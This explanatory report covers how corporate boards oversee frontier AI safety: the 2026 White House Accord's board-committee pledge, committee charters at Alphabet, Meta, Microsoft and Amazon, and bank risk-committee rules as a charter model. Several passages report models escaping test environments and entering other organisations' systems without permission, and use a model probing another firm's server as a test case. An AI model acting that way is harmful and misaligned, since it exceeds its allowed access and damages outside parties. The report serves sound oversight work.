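# Board Risk and Safety Committees at AI Companies

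## What a board safety committee is and what AI companies have promised

A board safety committee is a small group of directors who check how a company's managers deal with dangers to people. Mining companies and airlines have had such committees for years, and banks have similar risk committees. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024. In September 2026 the leaders of six American technology companies promised the White House that each company would designate a board committee to oversee the safety of its frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable of their time.

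### Boards, executives and committees

A company's executives, led by the chief executive, manage it full-time. They hire staff, set budgets, and decide what to build and when to sell it. The board of directors, often about ten people, oversees them. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Most directors have other jobs. They meet a handful of times a year and work largely from papers that executives prepare. The chief executive usually has a seat on the board and sometimes chairs it, so rules about boards rely heavily on independent directors, who have no job at the company and no tie to it that would bias their judgement.

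A full board has too little time to study every subject, so it assigns some of them to committees made up of a few directors. Each committee has a charter, a written document that sets out its task, its powers, who may belong to it and how often it meets. (American lawyers also use "charter" for the document that founds the company.) Much depends on the charter's details. It may let the committee make decisions or only make recommendations to the full board. It may or may not let members question staff without going through the chief executive, or hire their own advisers at the company's expense. The committee reports to the full board, and directors who do not sit on it remain responsible for the outcome.

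Audit committees are the most common kind. American stock exchanges require listed companies to have one, made up of independent directors, and US law makes that committee, rather than the executives, responsible for choosing and overseeing the accounting firm that checks the books. Because its members already deal with auditors and internal controls, the audit committee tends to take on other risks by default. A risk committee has a wider task. It oversees how the whole firm measures and limits risk, which in a bank mainly means the risk of losing money. A safety committee looks first at how the company's products or operations could hurt people.

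For AI companies, the difference between risk to the firm and risk to others can affect which dangers a board prioritizes. If a model gave a stranger real help with an attack on a hospital's computers, the company that built it might lose very little, so directors who rank dangers by expected loss to the company would give this one low priority. A committee's name is a poor guide to which kind of risk it handles, because a board can assign safety to its audit committee or set up a "risk" committee that spends most of its time on safety. Only the charter and meeting papers show what the members actually work on.

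### Where a frontier model can do harm

The obvious time of danger is when a company releases a model to customers. People can then use it for cyberattacks or to work on biological and chemical weapons, and any fault in its behaviour recurs wherever customers have installed it. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

Harm can come sooner than that, during training, which here includes the tests that developers run along the way. Engineers give models tools and computer access and let them act before anyone has measured what the models can do. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, lists several cases. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reported four instances in which Claude reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations'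 systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models also got beyond the test environment. The organisations whose systems Claude entered had not bought or installed anything.

After training a model and before releasing it, a company may have its own engineers use it to write code and run experiments. At this stage the model can have access to the company's most sensitive systems, and no outside users can notice problems. A committee that sees papers only when a product is about to launch would therefore miss two of the three points when it could ask for a delay.

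Executives and their staff are best placed to spot these dangers, but their plans also suffer most from a delay. Business Standard's *US AI accord* raised a related worry, that frontier developers do much of their own safety testing and so end up as the main judges of their own work. A board can partly correct for this because, unlike an internal safety team, it has authority over the chief executive. But directors also answer to shareholders who want growth, and they depend on executives for most of their information about the company.

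### The text of the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the fullest promise that AI companies have made about their boards. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI, which the president ordered federal agencies to adopt on the day of the signing, 29 September 2026; the Accord covers today's frontier models and does not depend on any more exotic technology. It runs to one page of text and a page of signatures. According to IANS, the signatories alongside President Trump were:

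- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk, founder of xAI
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia

The Hindustan Times reported that several others, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, came to the White House but did not sign.

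The signatories committed their companies to "four layers of controls and audits". The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems. For example, if a model in a test environment got onto the internet and started probing another firm's server, a monitor should raise the alarm and cut the connection. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work. In this example, the team would ask why the model got out and whether the engineers had closed the gap. The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator that examines the same controls without relying on the internal team's word. The fourth layer is the board committee.

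Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduced the wording on that committee. Each company is to designate an "independent committee of the board of directors". That committee will oversee the teams that operate the controls, as well as the auditors and evaluators inside and outside the company, and will "receive reports from" all of them. The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Several of these words deserve a slow reading:

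- "Designate" does not mean "create". A company could keep its promise by adding a line to the charter of its existing audit committee.
- "Independent" comes without a definition, so each company can pick its own test.
- "Receive reports from" is the most useful phrase of the lot. Read literally, it has the engineers and the auditors reporting to the directors, where in many companies the chief executive would summarise their work first.
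- "Ensure" is a heavy duty with no matching power. None of the four layers gives the committee authority to halt a training run, restrict internal use or hold back a release.

The phrase "training and deployment" also leaves a gap, because it may not cover models used only by a company's own staff. A company that reads "deployment" narrowly could leave internal use out of its monitoring, and so out of the committee's reports.

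Executives signed the Accord, but only a board can set up or empower one of its committees, and that committee would then oversee the people who signed. For two of the companies, it is also not immediately clear which board is meant. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and shareholders elect Alphabet's board. Musk signed for xAI, but a White House list from December includes SpaceX instead, which suggests that the committee would belong to the SpaceX board.

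### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. Five days after the signing, he set up a federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the material released by then that gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge. Breaking the pledge still carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, has treated companies' false public assurances, for instance about privacy, as deception. Nobody has tested whether it would treat the Accord the same way.

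The four layers also don't require a company to publish the committee's charter, its members' names or an auditor's findings, so the public might have no way to check these details. The signatories nevertheless wrote that the layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology.

The text says little about who may audit beyond the word "independent". It sets no qualifications, and Business Standard noted that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring, an American law firm, warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between AI companies to slow development. It also noted that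 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. The board committee and the dates that followed give outsiders something more definite to check.

### The dates of December 2026

Those dates came from a meeting on 3 December 2026 between members of the task force and representatives of the six companies. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quoted the White House statement on what the companies had agreed to.

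| Layer | What the companies agreed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Will aim to" hold a meeting that reviews compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

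The promise about the board committee has the weakest wording in the list. The companies "agreed to" form the team and hire the auditor, and "committed to" the minimum standards, but each only "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet". The meeting's subject, compliance with a one-page document, is also narrow. Directors could review it in an afternoon without discussing whether a particular model is safe enough to train further.

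Companies are to hire the external auditor a month before the deadline for the committee's meeting. Unless a company already has a working committee, its executives will probably choose the auditor who checks their own controls, and the directors will be left with that choice. American law prevents this in financial auditing by having the audit committee appoint the auditor. A board that wants the same protection could hold the committee's first meeting in December and approve the auditor then, or at least reserve the right to replace the firm.

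Semafor's reporters judged that the December meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire). It does to a degree, because companies now have dates they can miss. But Faisal (2026) observed in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no penalties for missing one. Some dates are also easier for outsiders to check than others. Companies have a reason to announce that they have hired an auditor, but board committees meet in private, so on 1 February 2027 outsiders will know whether a committee has met only if the company tells them. The task force's own report on the risks and opportunities of AI should arrive at about the same time, since the task force had 120 days from early October to write it.

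### Whether binding rules go as far

Binding rules on frontier models seldom specify how boards should oversee safety, and the EU comes closest to doing so. Its AI Act puts safety duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 offers one way to show compliance. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory assigns oversight of severe risks to its board, in the board's supervisory role, or to another suitable independent body. Giving the task to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, counts towards meeting that measure. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal governance, and to share concerns that staff raise through an anonymous channel with officers and directors every quarter, but it does not require a board committee.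 New York's RAISE Act follows much of the California approach. Crowell & Moring's summary of recent state laws lists transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits, but no board committee. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes "strong corporate governance" among its principles. Separately, an advisory committee of investors recommended in 2025 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, require companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI.

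### The steps in setting up a committee

Few outside rules cover these details, so each board has to settle them itself, and it helps to do so in a certain order. The board first chooses which committee will oversee AI: the audit committee, a risk committee or a new one. It then writes the charter. Next it sets the test of independence, before anyone proposes names, so that nobody can shape the test around a favoured candidate. It then picks members who can follow a technical argument and have the time to do it. The members arrange regular reports from staff and a way to learn what executives have left out of them. The board also decides who can stop training, internal use and release, and which events or test results require staff to go to the committee. It amends the charter if the first draft did not cover these decisions. Finally, the committee brings in outside organisations with enough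 access to test the company's models and controls, and the board decides how much of the committee's own work outsiders can see and judge.

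## Choosing which board committee oversees AI at large technology companies

The full board can oversee AI itself or delegate the job to the audit committee, a general risk committee, or a separate committee for safety or technology. This choice comes first because it largely determines how much time directors spend on AI and what questions they ask. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have each chosen differently.

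### Where a board can put the task

Keeping AI with the full board makes sense when AI is most of the company's strategy, because every director hears the same presentation and no committee can treat the subject as its own. But full boards have little time. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) and Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which the companies send to shareholders before their yearly vote, each record eight board meetings in 2025. Those meetings had to cover finance, acquisitions and lawsuits as well as AI safety. When a whole board is responsible for a subject, no particular director has to follow it up between meetings. Some directors are also executives. Three of Alphabet's ten directors are its two co-founders and its chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, chairs Meta's board. Oversight by the full board would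 fall short of the Accord, which calls for an independent committee.

The audit committee has the strongest tools for overseeing AI. It chooses the outside accounting firm and reviews the work of the company's internal auditors. The Accord's internal controls, checking team and external auditor closely resemble what audit committees already run for the accounts. But the committee's agenda is crowded. Alphabet's audit committee met thirteen times in 2025 and acted eight more times by written consent, on duties that range from tax to the reliability of the company's infrastructure. Boards also pick audit members for their financial knowledge. These members are used to asking whether a figure is correct, and many safety questions have no agreed figure. Experts can look at the same test results and disagree about how much a model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

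A general risk committee is more used to uncertain estimates and can weigh AI against the company's other risks. But it usually does so in categories such as legal, reputational and operational risk, where harm to outsiders may count for little. Its work also overlaps with the audit committee's, so the board has to define clearly what each committee covers.

A separate safety committee can consider harm to people first and devote its whole agenda to AI. Engineers know whom to contact, and the board can recruit directors for their knowledge of the subject. The main drawback is that few boards have many independent directors who can follow a technical argument. If the same few directors staff every committee, a new committee adds little attention to AI. The remaining directors may also stop following AI closely. A technology committee has the further risk that it may spend its meetings on which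 products to build and then review the dangers of plans it helped shape.

A separate safety committee looks like the better default for a company that trains frontier models, provided the board has at least three independent directors with time for it. One of them should also sit on the audit committee, so the safety committee can draw on the internal auditors. A board too small for this would do better to write a specific AI duty into its audit committee's charter, with reserved agenda time, than to create a second committee out of the same people. This advice is based on how committees work, because there are no measured results for AI committees yet.

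### The arrangements at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Neither Alphabet nor Meta has a separate safety committee. Both have published the charters of the committees whose duties come closest to overseeing AI, including Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* and Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025). Microsoft assigns AI oversight to a public policy committee. At Amazon, the closest published duty belongs to the committee that nominates directors.

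| | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Full board, with the Risk and Compliance Committee "as needed" | Audit & Privacy Committee | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee |
| Words on AI | None in the committee's charter | "generative AI", under product compliance | "responsible artificial intelligence", under the social impacts of technology | None in the board's summary of its task, which is "corporate social responsibility and related risks" |
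| Members | Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez, Robin Washington | Nancy Killefer (chair), Peggy Alford, John Arnold | Penny Pritzker (chair in 2025) and other independent directors | Jonathan Rubinstein, Jamie Gorelick and Andrew Ng, among others |
| Meetings | One in late 2025; the charter requires at least four a year | Five between June and December 2025; the committee sets its own schedule | Not established | Not established |
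| Model release | Absent from the charter | Absent from the charter | Absent from the passage on AI | Absent from the summary |

Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. In his letter to shareholders, board chair John Hennessy linked the change to "the unique issues posed by emerging technology". But AI doesn't appear in the committee's charter or in the proxy statement's chart of which committee oversees which risks. The charter also excludes any matter for which the board or another committee provides "direct oversight". Alphabet says the full board oversees AI, so read literally, the charter may give the committee no duty to look at AI. The committee may still do so in practice, because the charter also lets it take up any other topic it thinks it should address.

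Alphabet's new committee has the same three members and the same chair as the audit committee. One member, Robin Washington, also chairs the compensation committee and works full-time as president and chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce. The board and her three committees met 27 times in total in 2025, including only one meeting of the new committee. Any extra director time for AI would have to come from some of Alphabet's busiest directors.

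The charter is stronger on the committee's powers than on AI. Members can question any employee, inspect any record and hire advisers at Alphabet's expense. Managers with authority over risk and compliance may contact the committee directly at any time, although the charter doesn't name an executive who must report to it. The committee's most likely source of information on AI is Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, whose teams handle responsible AI development as well as government affairs, legal matters and compliance. If the committee relied on him alone, it would hear about AI from the same office that manages Alphabet's dealings with regulators.

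Meta's arrangement used to be more explicit. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) gave that committee principal responsibility for assisting the board with product compliance, including "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". In June 2025 Meta disbanded the committee, along with its audit and risk oversight committee, and moved most of their work into the new Audit & Privacy Committee. Generative AI appears in the twelfth of the new charter's seventeen duties, in a list with cybersecurity, the well-being of young users and the integrity of Meta's platforms. The new charter drops the word "development", which was the clearest basis for asking about a model before it became a product. Placing AI under product compliance narrows the subject further, because compliance mostly concerns whether a product obeys the law, and few laws limit what a frontier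 model may be able to do.

The same charter covers privacy in far more detail, largely because of a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission. Every quarter the committee must hear from management about the privacy programme and meet an outside assessor, partly without management present. It approves or rejects management's choice of assessor, and only a majority of its members can remove the assessor or the employees who run the programme. After the assessment held every two years, it reviews management's plan for fixing the problems. The charter sets no similar requirements for AI, but Meta's directors already know how to run such an arrangement and could copy it almost line by line.

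Meta also has a Risk & Strategy Committee, whose members are Charles Songhurst (chair), Marc Andreessen, John Arnold and Dana White. Under Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025), it reviews strategic initiatives, including technology and product development, and advises the board on balancing growth against risk. The charter does not mention AI or model release, and it sets no minimum number of meetings. Meta created the committee in June 2025, and it met twice that year. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, wrote to shareholders that the board had itself overseen AI strategy, including "the development of frontier models". So Meta divides oversight of AI between two committees and the full board, and it isn't obvious which of them should oversee severe dangers.

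At Microsoft, the committee's charter covers the effects of technology on society, "including privacy, digital safety, and responsible artificial intelligence". It also covers environmental sustainability, antitrust, trade and national security. Because the committee considers harm to others, it suits safety questions better than an audit committee, which focuses on the accounts. But AI is only one of seven subjects, and "responsible" AI often refers to fairness and transparency. A director who wanted to discuss a dangerous model still in training would first have to argue that the phrase covers it. A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Board Committees* lists Penny Pritzker as the committee's chair.

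The board's description in Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) is even vaguer. It assigns corporate social responsibility and the related risks "most relevant to the Company's operations" to the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. Those risks could include harm from AI, but each director has to decide whether they do. Lack of expertise is less of a problem, since committee member Andrew Ng is a prominent AI researcher.

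### What shareholders asked for

Investors asked a board to change how it assigns AI oversight in only one of the recent proposals. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education filed it for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, along with other investors, for Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026. They asked the board to add AI to the audit committee's charter. The committee would oversee responsible development and deployment of AI and the risks AI poses to the human rights of users and others, and would discuss significant matters with the full board.

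The investors' main argument was about the reorganisation that Hennessy had praised. They wrote that in October 2025, while spending on AI was climbing, Alphabet removed oversight of civil and human rights from its committee charters, where it had been since 2020. They also pointed out that Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast had each assigned AI to at least one committee.

Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal. It said that AI strategy was already a regular topic at full board meetings, so the entire board was accountable for it. It added that the Risk and Compliance Committee covered AI-related risks "as needed", and that broad charters let committees stay "nimble and flexible" as risks change. It also argued that the board's technical depth made "prescriptive charter updates unnecessary".

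The argument for flexibility has some force, because a charter that listed every technology would soon be out of date. But a charter can assign a subject to a committee without prescribing how to handle it, and Alphabet's own chart of responsibilities names cybersecurity. The phrase "as needed" also leaves open who decides when the need has arisen. If management decides, the committee will learn of a danger only when executives think it should. The board's expertise doesn't resolve the problem either, because the technical knowledge the board cites first belongs to the co-founders and the chief executive, whose company the committee is supposed to check.

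The investors' remedy was also flawed because it would have added AI to the agenda of Alphabet's busiest committee, and it focused on human rights rather than on whether a model was too dangerous to train or release.

The AI oversight proposal failed, as did the nine other shareholder proposals, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a company that sells data on corporate filings. Alphabet has a class of shares with ten votes each, but these don't seem to explain the result. When the analysts recounted the ballot without them, only the outcomes on executive pay and equal voting rights changed, so other shareholders apparently weren't persuaded by the AI oversight proposal either.

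At Meta's meeting on 27 May 2026, shareholders voted on two proposals, one for a report on oversight of the data Meta uses for AI and one for a data protection assessment of its chatbots. Neither asked for a change of committee. The board responded to the first proposal that it already oversaw AI data practices, "primarily through our audit & privacy committee". Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 504 million votes for the report and 4,447 million against, or about 10% support. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so that figure is a poor guide to other investors' views. If every ten-vote share went against the report, about a third of the other votes cast for or against it were in favour. The chatbot proposal received just under 7% of the votes cast for or against it.

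Microsoft's *2025 Final Proxy Voting Results* (2025) lists similar requests for reports on AI data and on the risks of censorship in generative AI. These reports would have given shareholders more information without changing which directors oversaw AI.

United for Respect's *AI Advisory Council Amazon Floor Resolution* (2026), put to Amazon's shareholders in May 2026, called for an independent council, made up mainly of hourly warehouse and frontline workers, to oversee AI and automation across the company. Its concerns included the systems Amazon uses in hiring, scheduling, discipline and dismissal. Workers could have told the company things that directors would never see, but the council would have been advisory, with no seats on the board. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) reports that the board opposed every shareholder proposal and that none passed. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN)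 Proxy Filing summary* describes a proposal on AI oversight from an earlier ballot.

Ballots are an imperfect record of what investors want, because a company can keep some proposals off them. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy filing summary* states that Amazon excluded nine of thirteen proposals, apparently in 2026, after talks with the investors and a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission. A group including SOC Investment Group and Oxfam America objected to the exclusion of new proposals and urged votes against directors Rubinstein, Gorelick and Ng, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)*, a page in an investor database. Those three sit on the committee that oversees Amazon's social responsibility, so the directors closest to AI oversight also helped decide which complaints about the company reached a vote.

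### Which committees the Accord's signatories might name

Of these four companies, only Alphabet and Meta signed the Accord. Alphabet's risk charter and both of Meta's charters date from 2025, before the Accord existed, so none of them designates the promised committee. The December timetable did not name one either, so the choice remains open at all six companies, including Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. A company may have chosen privately, however.

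At Alphabet, choosing between the audit committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee would make little difference at first, because both have the same members. The Risk and Compliance Committee has more room on its agenda, but Alphabet would need to amend the clause in that committee's charter that excludes matters under the board's direct oversight, because the clause could exclude AI.

At Meta, the Audit & Privacy Committee is the better candidate to oversee AI. It already supervises an outside assessor and must meet stricter tests of independence than the Risk & Strategy Committee, though it has a fuller agenda. The Risk & Strategy Committee has time to spare, but it focuses mainly on growth and new products, so it would be reviewing the safety of initiatives it had just helped assess as opportunities.

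### How to recognise a poor allocation

One way to test an allocation of oversight is to work out who would handle a particular incident. Suppose a model in training escapes its test environment and starts probing another company's server. At Meta, the Audit & Privacy Committee oversees cybersecurity as part of product compliance, but a model in training isn't yet a product. The Risk & Strategy Committee oversees technology and product development, and the board has described the development of frontier models as its own concern. Each group could reasonably believe that another was handling the incident. Only John Arnold sits on both committees, so a good deal would depend on him noticing the confusion.

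At Alphabet, the same event could be an "operational" risk for the Risk and Compliance Committee or a matter of "operations and infrastructure" for the audit committee. The matter would reach the same three directors either way, because they sit on both committees, but this would no longer hold if the board changed the members of one committee.

A board can run this test in an afternoon. The company secretary, who organises the board's meetings, describes the incident to each committee chair separately and asks who would take the first call. If each chair names the other's committee, no committee has the job. The secretary can usefully repeat the test with a model that only the company's own engineers use and with one that is about to go on sale, because a charter written around products may cover only the second.

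The other common fault is treating AI as one item among many, which is harder to notice because the charter does mention AI. In Meta's charter, four of the seventeen duties are wholly about privacy, and only two words in one duty refer to generative AI. A short mention proves little, since directors may still discuss AI at length. The past year's agendas are better evidence. If AI came up only in management's general compliance report, or only after bad publicity, the committee has been receiving news about AI rather than overseeing it. Another sign of weak oversight is that nobody on the committee can name the company's most capable model in training, or the last time its staff reported a safety problem.

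A board that adds AI to an existing committee's work should also remove other duties or add meetings. Otherwise, the committee will usually put legal deadlines for the accounts ahead of AI. To close gaps between committees, the board can make one committee responsible for the safety of frontier models during training, internal use and release. The charters of related committees can then require them to pass on anything they learn that is relevant to the safety of those models.

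## Writing the charter, with bank risk committees as the model

Once a board has chosen a committee, it has to write down the committee's duties and powers. Large banks have had to do this since the financial crisis of 2008, and US regulators fitted the main requirements onto about a page. Much of that page would suit an AI developer with small changes. Risk measurement is the hardest part to copy, because AI companies lack the agreed methods that banks use to quantify their main risks.

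### Why regulators required risk committees

Before 2008, many bank boards left risk to the audit committee or had a risk committee that did little. Lehman Brothers' risk committee reportedly met only twice in 2007, the year before the investment bank's failure set off the worst of the financial crisis.

The British government asked Sir David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to examine how bank boards had performed. The Walker Review, published in November 2009, recommended that the largest listed banks and life insurers each set up a board risk committee separate from the audit committee. Walker reasoned that audit committees were already busy and mostly look back at results, whereas overseeing risk means judging what could happen next. He also wanted each firm to have a chief risk officer (CRO), the executive responsible for measuring and limiting its risks. The CRO would have direct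 access to the risk committee's chair and could be removed only with the board's agreement.

Walker blamed the failures of bank boards more on behaviour than on organisation, because directors had often not challenged confident executives. This limits what any charter can achieve, since it can give directors the right to ask awkward questions but can't ensure that they do.

American regulators reached similar conclusions. The OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, saw weaknesses in governance and risk management at large banks during the crisis and drew up "heightened expectations" for them. Congress went further in section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which directed the Federal Reserve to require a risk committee at every listed bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with at least $10 billion in assets. The committee had to oversee risk across the whole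 company and include at least one risk management expert. Congress let the Federal Reserve decide how many independent directors the committee needed, and the Federal Reserve set the detailed requirements in Regulation YY in 2014.

### The US rule, clause by clause

Regulation YY contains two nearly identical versions of the risk committee requirement. Section 252.22 covers holding companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) prints it in full. Section 252.33 covers larger ones, and its current text is in *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* on eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations.

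An earlier version of section 252.22, which LegalFix reproduces, set the size threshold for listed companies at $10 billion. Congress raised it to $50 billion in 2018, and the Federal Reserve rewrote its rules the following year. A company that crosses $50 billion has at least two years to comply, and it can drop the committee only after four consecutive quarters below that threshold.

The committee must have a written charter that the board approves. The committee approves and periodically reviews the risk policies for the company's global operations, and a policy it rejects cannot take effect. It also oversees the systems that put those policies into practice. Those systems must identify emerging risks, keep the risk staff independent and connect risk management to executives' goals and pay.

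Overseeing risk must also be the committee's "sole and exclusive function". A similar rule, also in the eCFR, bars the government-sponsored companies that finance American mortgages from combining the risk committee with any other. Both rules protect the committee's time. Meta's Audit & Privacy Committee, which has seventeen duties, could not satisfy either.

The rule calls for an "independent committee" but sets a detailed test only for the chair. The chair cannot have worked for the company in the past three years or belong to the immediate family of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. The chair must also be independent under the rules for listed companies. If the bank has no listed shares, it must satisfy the Federal Reserve that the chair would pass a stock exchange's test. An AI developer that is still private could also hold its chair to a stock exchange's test.

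At least one member must have experience managing risk at "large, complex financial firms". The old version for smaller banks required only experience at "large, complex firms", so someone from an airline or a chemical company would have qualified.

The committee must meet and receive reports from the CRO at least quarterly, and it must keep full records of its proceedings, including its decisions about risk. The CRO reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and must tell the committee about emerging risks and control failures. The company must pay the CRO in a way that doesn't discourage an honest assessment. But the rule doesn't cover dismissal, so a chief executive could in principle fire, without asking the committee, a CRO who brought bad news.

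Section 252.34 covers in more detail the risk that a bank runs out of cash to pay what it owes. The board sets the acceptable level of this risk every year and checks at least twice a year that executives are staying within it. The risk committee approves an emergency funding plan and any material change to it before executives make the change. The plan must name the team that would run it, set the triggers for using it and list early warning signs, and the bank must rehearse it. A review function, independent of the people who raise the bank's funds, reports problems in writing to the board or the committee. These provisions are more useful for an AI charter than the general ones because they show how a committee can oversee a single fast-moving danger.

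According to the text in force in July 2026, the risk committee clauses were last amended in November 2019. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists changes to Regulation YY that took effect on 2 November 2026, but they concern stress tests. The thresholds could still change. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October that its board would consider raising fixed-dollar thresholds to account for inflation and growth, then adjusting them every five years, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that staff were still developing the proposal. Raising the $50 billion threshold for listed companies would probably take a new law, because Congress wrote that figure into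 the Act.

### How the EU, UK and Basel versions differ

Article 76 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive requires significant banks to have a risk committee. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, also addressed risk committees in its 2015 corporate governance principles, which have no legal force until a country adopts them.

| | US Regulation YY | EU Article 76 | Basel principles |
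|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the audit committee | Yes | Yes for significant banks; supervisors may let others combine the two | Yes, though it may take on related tasks such as finance |
| Independence | Test for the chair only | No member may be an executive | Independent chair and majority; the chair leads neither the board nor another committee |
| Expertise | One experienced member | Every member must understand the bank's risk strategy | Members with risk management experience |
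| Role | Approves risk policies | Advises the board, which stays responsible for risk | Makes recommendations to the board and reviews policies at least yearly |
| Dismissing the head of risk | No clause | The board, in its supervisory role, must agree first | The board or its risk committee must approve |

Article 76 also lets the board and the committee decide what information on risk they receive, in what format and how often. No US clause is as direct. Under the US text, a CRO could meet the quarterly reporting duty with a long report that gave the directors little useful information.

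Britain kept the EU requirement in its own rules after leaving the bloc. Since 2016 it has also required the chair of a large bank's risk committee to get a regulator's approval for the role, and the regulator can take action against the chair personally over failures in the area the role covers. A company cannot create that kind of liability in a charter.

An AI developer can draw on several of these models instead of adopting one whole. The American power to approve policies is worth combining with the EU's rules on control over information, the European protection against dismissal, and the Basel rule that the chair should not lead another committee. Roger Ferguson, who chairs both the audit and risk committees at Alphabet, would not meet the Basel rule if it applied to technology companies.

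### Which bank clauses carry over

| Bank clause | Verdict | Version for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from $50 billion in assets | Change | Applies from the planning of the first frontier model, with no grace period |
| Written charter approved by the board | Carries over | The company also publishes it |
| Approves and reviews risk policies | Carries over | Approves the company's safety framework |
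| Sole function | Carries over | Works only on the safety of frontier models |
| Covers global operations | Carries over | Includes subsidiaries and contractors who run tests |
| Independent chair | Change | All members are independent |
| Member with experience at financial firms | Change | Experience of severe technical hazards, for instance in aviation or nuclear power |
| Quarterly meetings | Change | A meeting every two months, plus urgent ones |
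| Reports from the CRO | Change | A head of safety takes the CRO's place |
| Full records | Carries over | An outside auditor reads them |
| Yearly limit on liquidity risk | Change | Test results that count as too dangerous, fixed in advance |
| Emergency funding plan | Change | A rehearsed plan for an escaped or stolen model |
| Capital ratio | No equivalent | A written safety case |

The capital ratio is the largest gap. A bank's capital is roughly the money that shareholders have put in or left in, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The ratio is that capital divided by the bank's assets, weighted by how risky they are. A bank with $8 billion of the best-quality capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8%, against an international minimum of 4.5%. Even a director with little financial training can see that the ratio has fallen from 8% to 5% and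 ask why.

Tests of frontier models don't produce a number like a bank's capital ratio. A test might show that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but nobody knows what score would make an attack on a hospital likely, and the same model might do better with different tools. Capital also covers a bank's losses, and AI developers have no comparable cushion to protect the people their models harm. The best available substitute is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The committee can read it alongside danger thresholds, which are test results that the company agreed beforehand would require more safeguards or a halt. Judging a safety case takes more skill than reading a ratio, and executives can make a weak case look persuasive.

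The clause on records also needs adjusting, because government examiners can ask to see a bank's minutes but no examiner has that role at an AI company. The external auditor whom the Accord requires could read the AI company's minutes instead.

The company's structure may create another problem. The US rule for foreign banks (copy at CustomsMobile) allows the committee for American operations to sit on either the global board or the board of the main US subsidiary. Either way, the bank must give the committee enough information to do its job. This approach suits Google and xAI, where the committee will probably belong to the parent's board while most of the engineers work in a subsidiary.

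### What banks did not need

Bank losses usually build up over thousands of loans and trades, so a committee can do most of its work by setting limits. At an AI company, a single training run or release can account for much of a year's risk. Under section 252.34 of the bank rule, senior management approves a new product after checking that its effect on the bank's cash is within the agreed tolerance. If an AI developer copied this provision, its executives would approve their own releases.

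An AI company's charter needs to give the committee powers over particular models, and these should cover training and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has some power to hold back releases. A board can usually grant these powers, because Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets a board give a committee most of its own powers.
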